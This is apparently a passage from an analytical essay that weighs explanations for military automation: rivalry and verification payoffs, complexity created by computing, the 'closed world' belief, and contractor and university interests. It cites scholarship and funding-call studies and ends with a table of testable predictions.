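A promise to keep human review doesn't change these payoffs, but verification can. Suppose inspectors have a chance q of catching a violation early enough for the other side to automate too. A side that cheats gets 2 if it escapes notice and −4 if it is caught. The expected payoff from cheating is 2(1 − q) − 4q, or 2 − 6q, which is negative if q is above one third. With a 50% chance of detection, cheating yields −1 on average, so a side that expects its rival to comply does better by complying. A side that expects its rival to cheat still does better by cheating, so each also needs some confidence that the other will comply.

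Inspection is difficult because a software update can turn a weapon that waits for approval into one that does not. The two sides could instead limit something visible, such as how close certain forces come to the border, which would give both more warning and make speed less valuable. If this cut A from 4 to 1, automating would leave a side 1 worse off whatever its rival did, and neither would need to inspect the other's software. A country can get part of this benefit alone by making its forces harder to destroy in a surprise attack, which is the argument for relying on submarines instead of missile silos.

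Official documents show the same pattern. In 2021, the American AI commission expected AI to leave people less time to decide, and called for more AI in response. *Imaginaries of omniscience* (Suchman, 2022) objects that the commission was proposing more autonomous weapons to solve a problem that automated weapons had created. *Basic Research, Lethal Effects* (Widder, Gururaja and Suchman, 2024) quotes a 2020 call for research proposals in which the Pentagon declared that the world was in a race for AI "regardless of whether possessing AI capabilities equates with power".

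But rivalry cannot explain every case. The Taliban had no automated command system when the US Air Force said it was drowning in drone video, and Israel did not build Lavender to keep up with a similar system in Gaza. The game also assumes that the faster side gains, but A may be small or even negative if a fast system often attacks the wrong targets.

Governments can also exaggerate how far behind they are. Widder and colleagues point out that the American defence budget in 2023 was larger than those of the next ten countries combined. That is a reason to question claims that American dominance is eroding, although a country that spends more overall can still have slower missiles.

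### Complexity that automation creates

The demands on people can also rise when no enemy is causing them to. In *Trapped in the Net* (1997), Gene Rochlin argued that computing had changed from a tool people used to answer questions into something that dominated their lives through its complexity, unpredictability and unreliability. Ladkin, who discussed the book soon after it appeared, explains that Rochlin linked this change to the move from separate machines to networks. Ladkin compares it to cars, which take people where they want to go but need roads that come to dominate the landscape.

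Rochlin applied the idea to financial markets, air transport and the armed forces, with sections on the 1991 Gulf War, the Stark and the airliner shot down over the Persian Gulf. According to Salon's *Little crashes lead to big crashes* (1997), he was concerned that computers and networks make demands that people are "constitutionally incapable of handling". Advocates of automation also argue from this incapacity, but Rochlin thought the machines were causing much of it.

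Van Creveld made a similar point about military computers, quoted in *A Digitized, Efficient Model of War* (Barrett-Taylor and Wilde, 2025). Armed forces first bought computers because they had so much information to manage. The computers and the networks between them greatly increased the amount of information, in "an escalating spiral to which there was no clear logical end".

Goldfarb and Lindsay (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence in War*, give an economic reason why automation may leave people with more to do. They divide a decision into data, prediction, judgement and action. Prediction means filling in missing information, such as tomorrow's weather or the identity of a blurred object. Judgement means deciding how much each possible outcome matters. As machine learning makes prediction easier, they expect good data and human judgement to become more valuable, just as people buy more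 butter when bread becomes cheaper.

Suppose software is 80% sure that a building is an ammunition store. Let V be the value of destroying a real one and H the harm of hitting a civilian building. A strike makes sense only if 0.8V is greater than 0.2H, so H must be less than four times V. A commander who sets H at ten times V would need to be about 91% sure. Better software can raise the 80%, but somebody still has to decide how H compares with V. If the software makes a thousand such predictions a day, the commander must either judge each case or set one rule in advance, which works well only if the cases are alike.

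Goldfarb and Lindsay therefore expect the best division of work to depend on the task:

| | Plenty of good data | Little good data |
|---|---|---|
| **Clear goals** | Machines have the advantage, as in logistics | Automation is risky, as in targeting errors |
| **Difficult judgement** | People and machines work together, as in intelligence and planning | People have the advantage, as in strategy and command |

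Lindsay (2023), in *War Is from Mars, AI Is from Venus*, was more sceptical. He joked that war at machine speed was "just 10 years away, and it always will be". The economist Erik Brynjolfsson and the computer scientist Tom Mitchell had listed eight conditions that favour machine learning, including clear inputs and outputs, many past examples, measurable goals, no long chains of reasoning and a situation that changes slowly. Lindsay thought war rarely met these conditions. He found the need for slow change ironic, since people expected AI to make war change faster. He thought AI would do best in the parts of war that most resemble peace, such as administration, and expected enemies to feed it false data or move the conflict to places it had not trained for.

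Some of this scepticism has not held up. AI can now do many tasks without thousands of examples of each, and it can reason at length and well enough to solve open problems in mathematics. In the Air Force's 2025 tests, the best tool produced workable plans about twice as often as people did. Less than three years after Lindsay's article, American forces used Maven and Claude to help select targets for a major air campaign. Targeting is far from office work, and the joke about ten years now looks wrong, at least for air strikes.

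Lindsay's emphasis on data and judgement has held up better. The best-supported explanation for the Minab school strike is an outdated record, which faster prediction could not have corrected. The dispute over Lavender was partly about who counted as a member of Hamas, which is a matter of judgement. Lindsay also expected armed forces to become more dependent on civilian technology, and the Pentagon's quarrel with Anthropic shows the trouble this dependence can cause.

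Lindsay's claim that AI would make armed forces "more reliant on people, not less" is harder to test. If twenty soldiers with Maven did the targeting work of 2,000, the headquarters needed far fewer people. He could reply that this leaves out the engineers and data specialists who keep the system running, and that each remaining soldier's judgement matters more. A fair test would count everyone the system needs, including the contractor's staff.

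The best reply to Lindsay is that much of the supporting work may also be automated. He expected people to repair systems, connect databases and adapt software as a war changed, but AI can now do a lot of that. Lacey notes that Anthropic's models were writing as much as 80% of their own code. People would still have to decide which outcomes matter and take responsibility for them, and like the operators Bainbridge studied, they would be left with the hardest part of the job.

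### The closed world

The fourth explanation concerns what armed forces believe about war. In the AI Now Institute's *What is AI*, Suchman observes that robots have succeeded in places that people arranged to suit the robots, such as assembly lines and Amazon's warehouses, though even there workers do the tasks the robots can't.

The historian Paul Edwards used the term "closed world" for the idea that technology could monitor and control the whole globe. As Suchman explains, he traced this idea from the American policy of containing communism in the 1940s, through the Vietnam War, to the arms race of the 1980s. He wrote that computers made the closed world work "as technology, as political system, and as ideological mirage". Computers did real work, but they also made complete control seem possible when it was not.

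One of Edwards's main examples is Operation Igloo White. The United States placed sensors along the Ho Chi Minh Trail, North Vietnam's supply route to the south, and sent their signals to a computer centre in Thailand, where staff directed the attack. He found a wide gap between official claims of success and the pessimism of independent observers, including American soldiers. Barrett-Taylor and Wilde call the project mildly successful at best and say the enemy easily fooled the sensors.

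Suchman argues that the belief survives such disappointments because armed forces treat the confusion of war as a failure to connect their information. Each disappointment then becomes a reason to buy more sensors and networks, and when these produce too much data, AI becomes the next remedy. She applies this to Joint All-Domain Command and Control, a Pentagon plan to link the sensors and weapons of all the services. In April 2021 a vice admiral promoting the plan said officials were "still working to define" its guiding aim.

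Suchman also criticises Robert Work, the commission's vice-chair. Work cited a study of almost a thousand engagements in Afghanistan, in which mistaken identification caused half of the attacks on civilians or protected sites. Because people had made all of these mistakes, he thought it a moral duty to find out whether AI could do better. Suchman stresses that this benefit is unproven, but Work himself called it a hypothesis that still had to be proved, so he did not hold it purely on faith. Her case is stronger against his claim that autonomous weapons would comply with the laws of war, which he based on the assumption that nobody would design them to be indiscriminate. She treats this as a non-argument, and a weapon can indeed be indiscriminate without anyone intending it.

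The most systematic evidence for the closed-world explanation comes from Widder and colleagues, who studied how the Pentagon asks for research. Of 46,175 funding calls in a government database, 9,292 came from the Pentagon, and the researchers kept the 7,187 documents in PDF format. The calls ran from 2007 to 2023. The researchers used software to search them, find programmes that recurred each year and sort passages by topic. They then read a selection closely, including calls for three long-running basic research programmes, and searched DARPA's calls for mentions of AI, finding 101 results.

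Researchers have found a formula in calls for research, which they name "one small problem". A call praises a technique, admits that it does not yet work in realistic conditions and asks for research to fix this. For example, a 2021 call praised the "dramatic success" of reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error, at games such as chess and Go, but doubted whether it would work on practical problems. In 2010 DARPA wanted a camera that could recognise what people were doing and predict what they would do next. In 2022 it was still asking for software to analyse activity in images, this time with a human analyst to teach it.

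The capacity argument also appears in some of the calls. One was for battlefield networks that could handle "dynamics that exceed human op-tempos", meaning events too fast for people. A fellowship programme's 2016 call was for neuroscience that would help soldiers cope with the growing volume of data from their weapons and recover from brain injuries. The programme's later calls still mentioned overload, but otherwise shifted to using brain research to improve AI and connecting soldiers to AI systems.

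The "one small problem" formula does not by itself show that officials are acting on faith, since a cancer charity might also praise a promising drug and ask for research into its side effects. Comparing the Pentagon's funding calls with civilian ones would show whether the Pentagon is unusual, and a record of how often the promised technology arrived would show whether its optimism was justified. Widder and colleagues describe their findings as indicative. Funding calls also show only what an agency hoped for, not what it later bought or used.

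Some of their findings suggest that officials paid attention to evidence. Calls from 2017 and 2018 criticised deep learning, the method behind most modern AI, and one referred to its "crippling fragility". Several calls banned it from proposals. By 2020 the tone had changed, and one call cited the success of self-driving cars, which were still in limited trials. The evidence did not yet justify this enthusiasm, but the technology later improved greatly.

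The closed-world explanation also explains little about weapons such as Phalanx, whose job is narrow enough for engineers to come fairly close to specifying in advance every situation it will face. Suchman's criticism is much stronger when officials expect the same success across a whole war.

### Contractors and agencies

Money and careers may keep the argument going even when nobody believes in total control. Suchman notes that the AI commission's members included current and former managers from Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle, all of whom arguably stood to gain from more AI spending. Scale AI's *Agentic Warfare*, a contractor's case for using AI agents in war, calls them "a definitive break from the past". Lacey calls a paper by Scale the only major one that comes close to capturing the size of the coming change, so a company promoting its own field can also shape debate among officers.

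Universities also have a financial stake. Carnegie Mellon gets 42% of its research funding from the Pentagon, according to Widder and colleagues. Lindsay explains that such interests are hard to resist because a few companies and offices receive most of a programme's benefits while the risks are spread widely, which gives supporters more reason to speak up than critics. He recalls that Parnas heard people defend missile-defence software they knew could not be built, on the grounds that the project might pay for some good research.

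Agencies may also prefer knowledge that suits their existing systems. In Iraq and Afghanistan, the US military sent Human Terrain Teams to learn about local culture. Barrett-Taylor and Wilde argue that commanders largely set the teams' work aside as remote surveillance and targeting became dominant, because it did not fit the established ways of handling information. Barrett-Taylor and Wilde see targeting systems partly as a means of control within the military.

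People with a stake in an argument can still be right. The company that makes Phalanx profits from the gun, but ships may need it. The critics have commitments too, since Widder and colleagues openly oppose American militarism.

Several kinds of evidence would help separate interest from need. If a force needs a machine, it should be able to measure the work its staff cannot finish, and people who gain nothing from the purchase should find the same shortage. RAND did this kind of check when it told the Air Force that the forecast of 117,000 video analysts was fictitious. A real need should also shrink when the workload falls or a cheaper remedy succeeds. Interest becomes the more likely explanation if an agency never works out the cost of hiring more staff or collecting less data, and asks for more money whether or not the last system worked.

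### How the explanations fit together

Most of these explanations can be true at once. For example, a rival builds a faster missile, which creates a real gap in the defender's ability to respond. The defender automates and then needs specialists to run and repair the new system. Officials and contractors then apply the same reasoning to planning, even though there is no incoming missile to respond to.

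Lacey expects machines to take over the work of controlling a battle, while Lindsay expects automation to create more work for people. Lacey also describes war as "mathematical attrition" that a good enough machine could calculate, but Suchman thinks the most important facts, such as who is an enemy, depend partly on the categories and actions of the force doing the calculating.

| Explanation | What it predicts | What would count against it |
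|---|---|---|
| Real gap | Independent tests find overload, and automated forces beat those with human review | Forces with human review do just as well |
| Rivalry | A force automates when its rival does, and slows down under verified limits | It automates just as fast against enemies without such machines |
| New complexity | Each system adds repair, checking and coordination | Total work falls and stays down |
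| Closed-world belief | Failures lead to requests for more data and more machines | Agencies abandon the approach when it fails |
| Interest | Requests follow budgets and sales more closely than workload | Requests fall when the workload does |

A successful tool would be a good test of these explanations. Suppose software saves a targeting staff an hour on each target. If the problem was simply a real gap, the staff should catch up and have time to check their work. If the cause is rivalry, the commander will use the hour to attack faster, for fear that the enemy will do the same. If Rochlin and Lindsay are right, the staff will spend much of the hour correcting data and keeping the software running. An armed force could test this by recording how its staff spend their time before and after it adopts the software.
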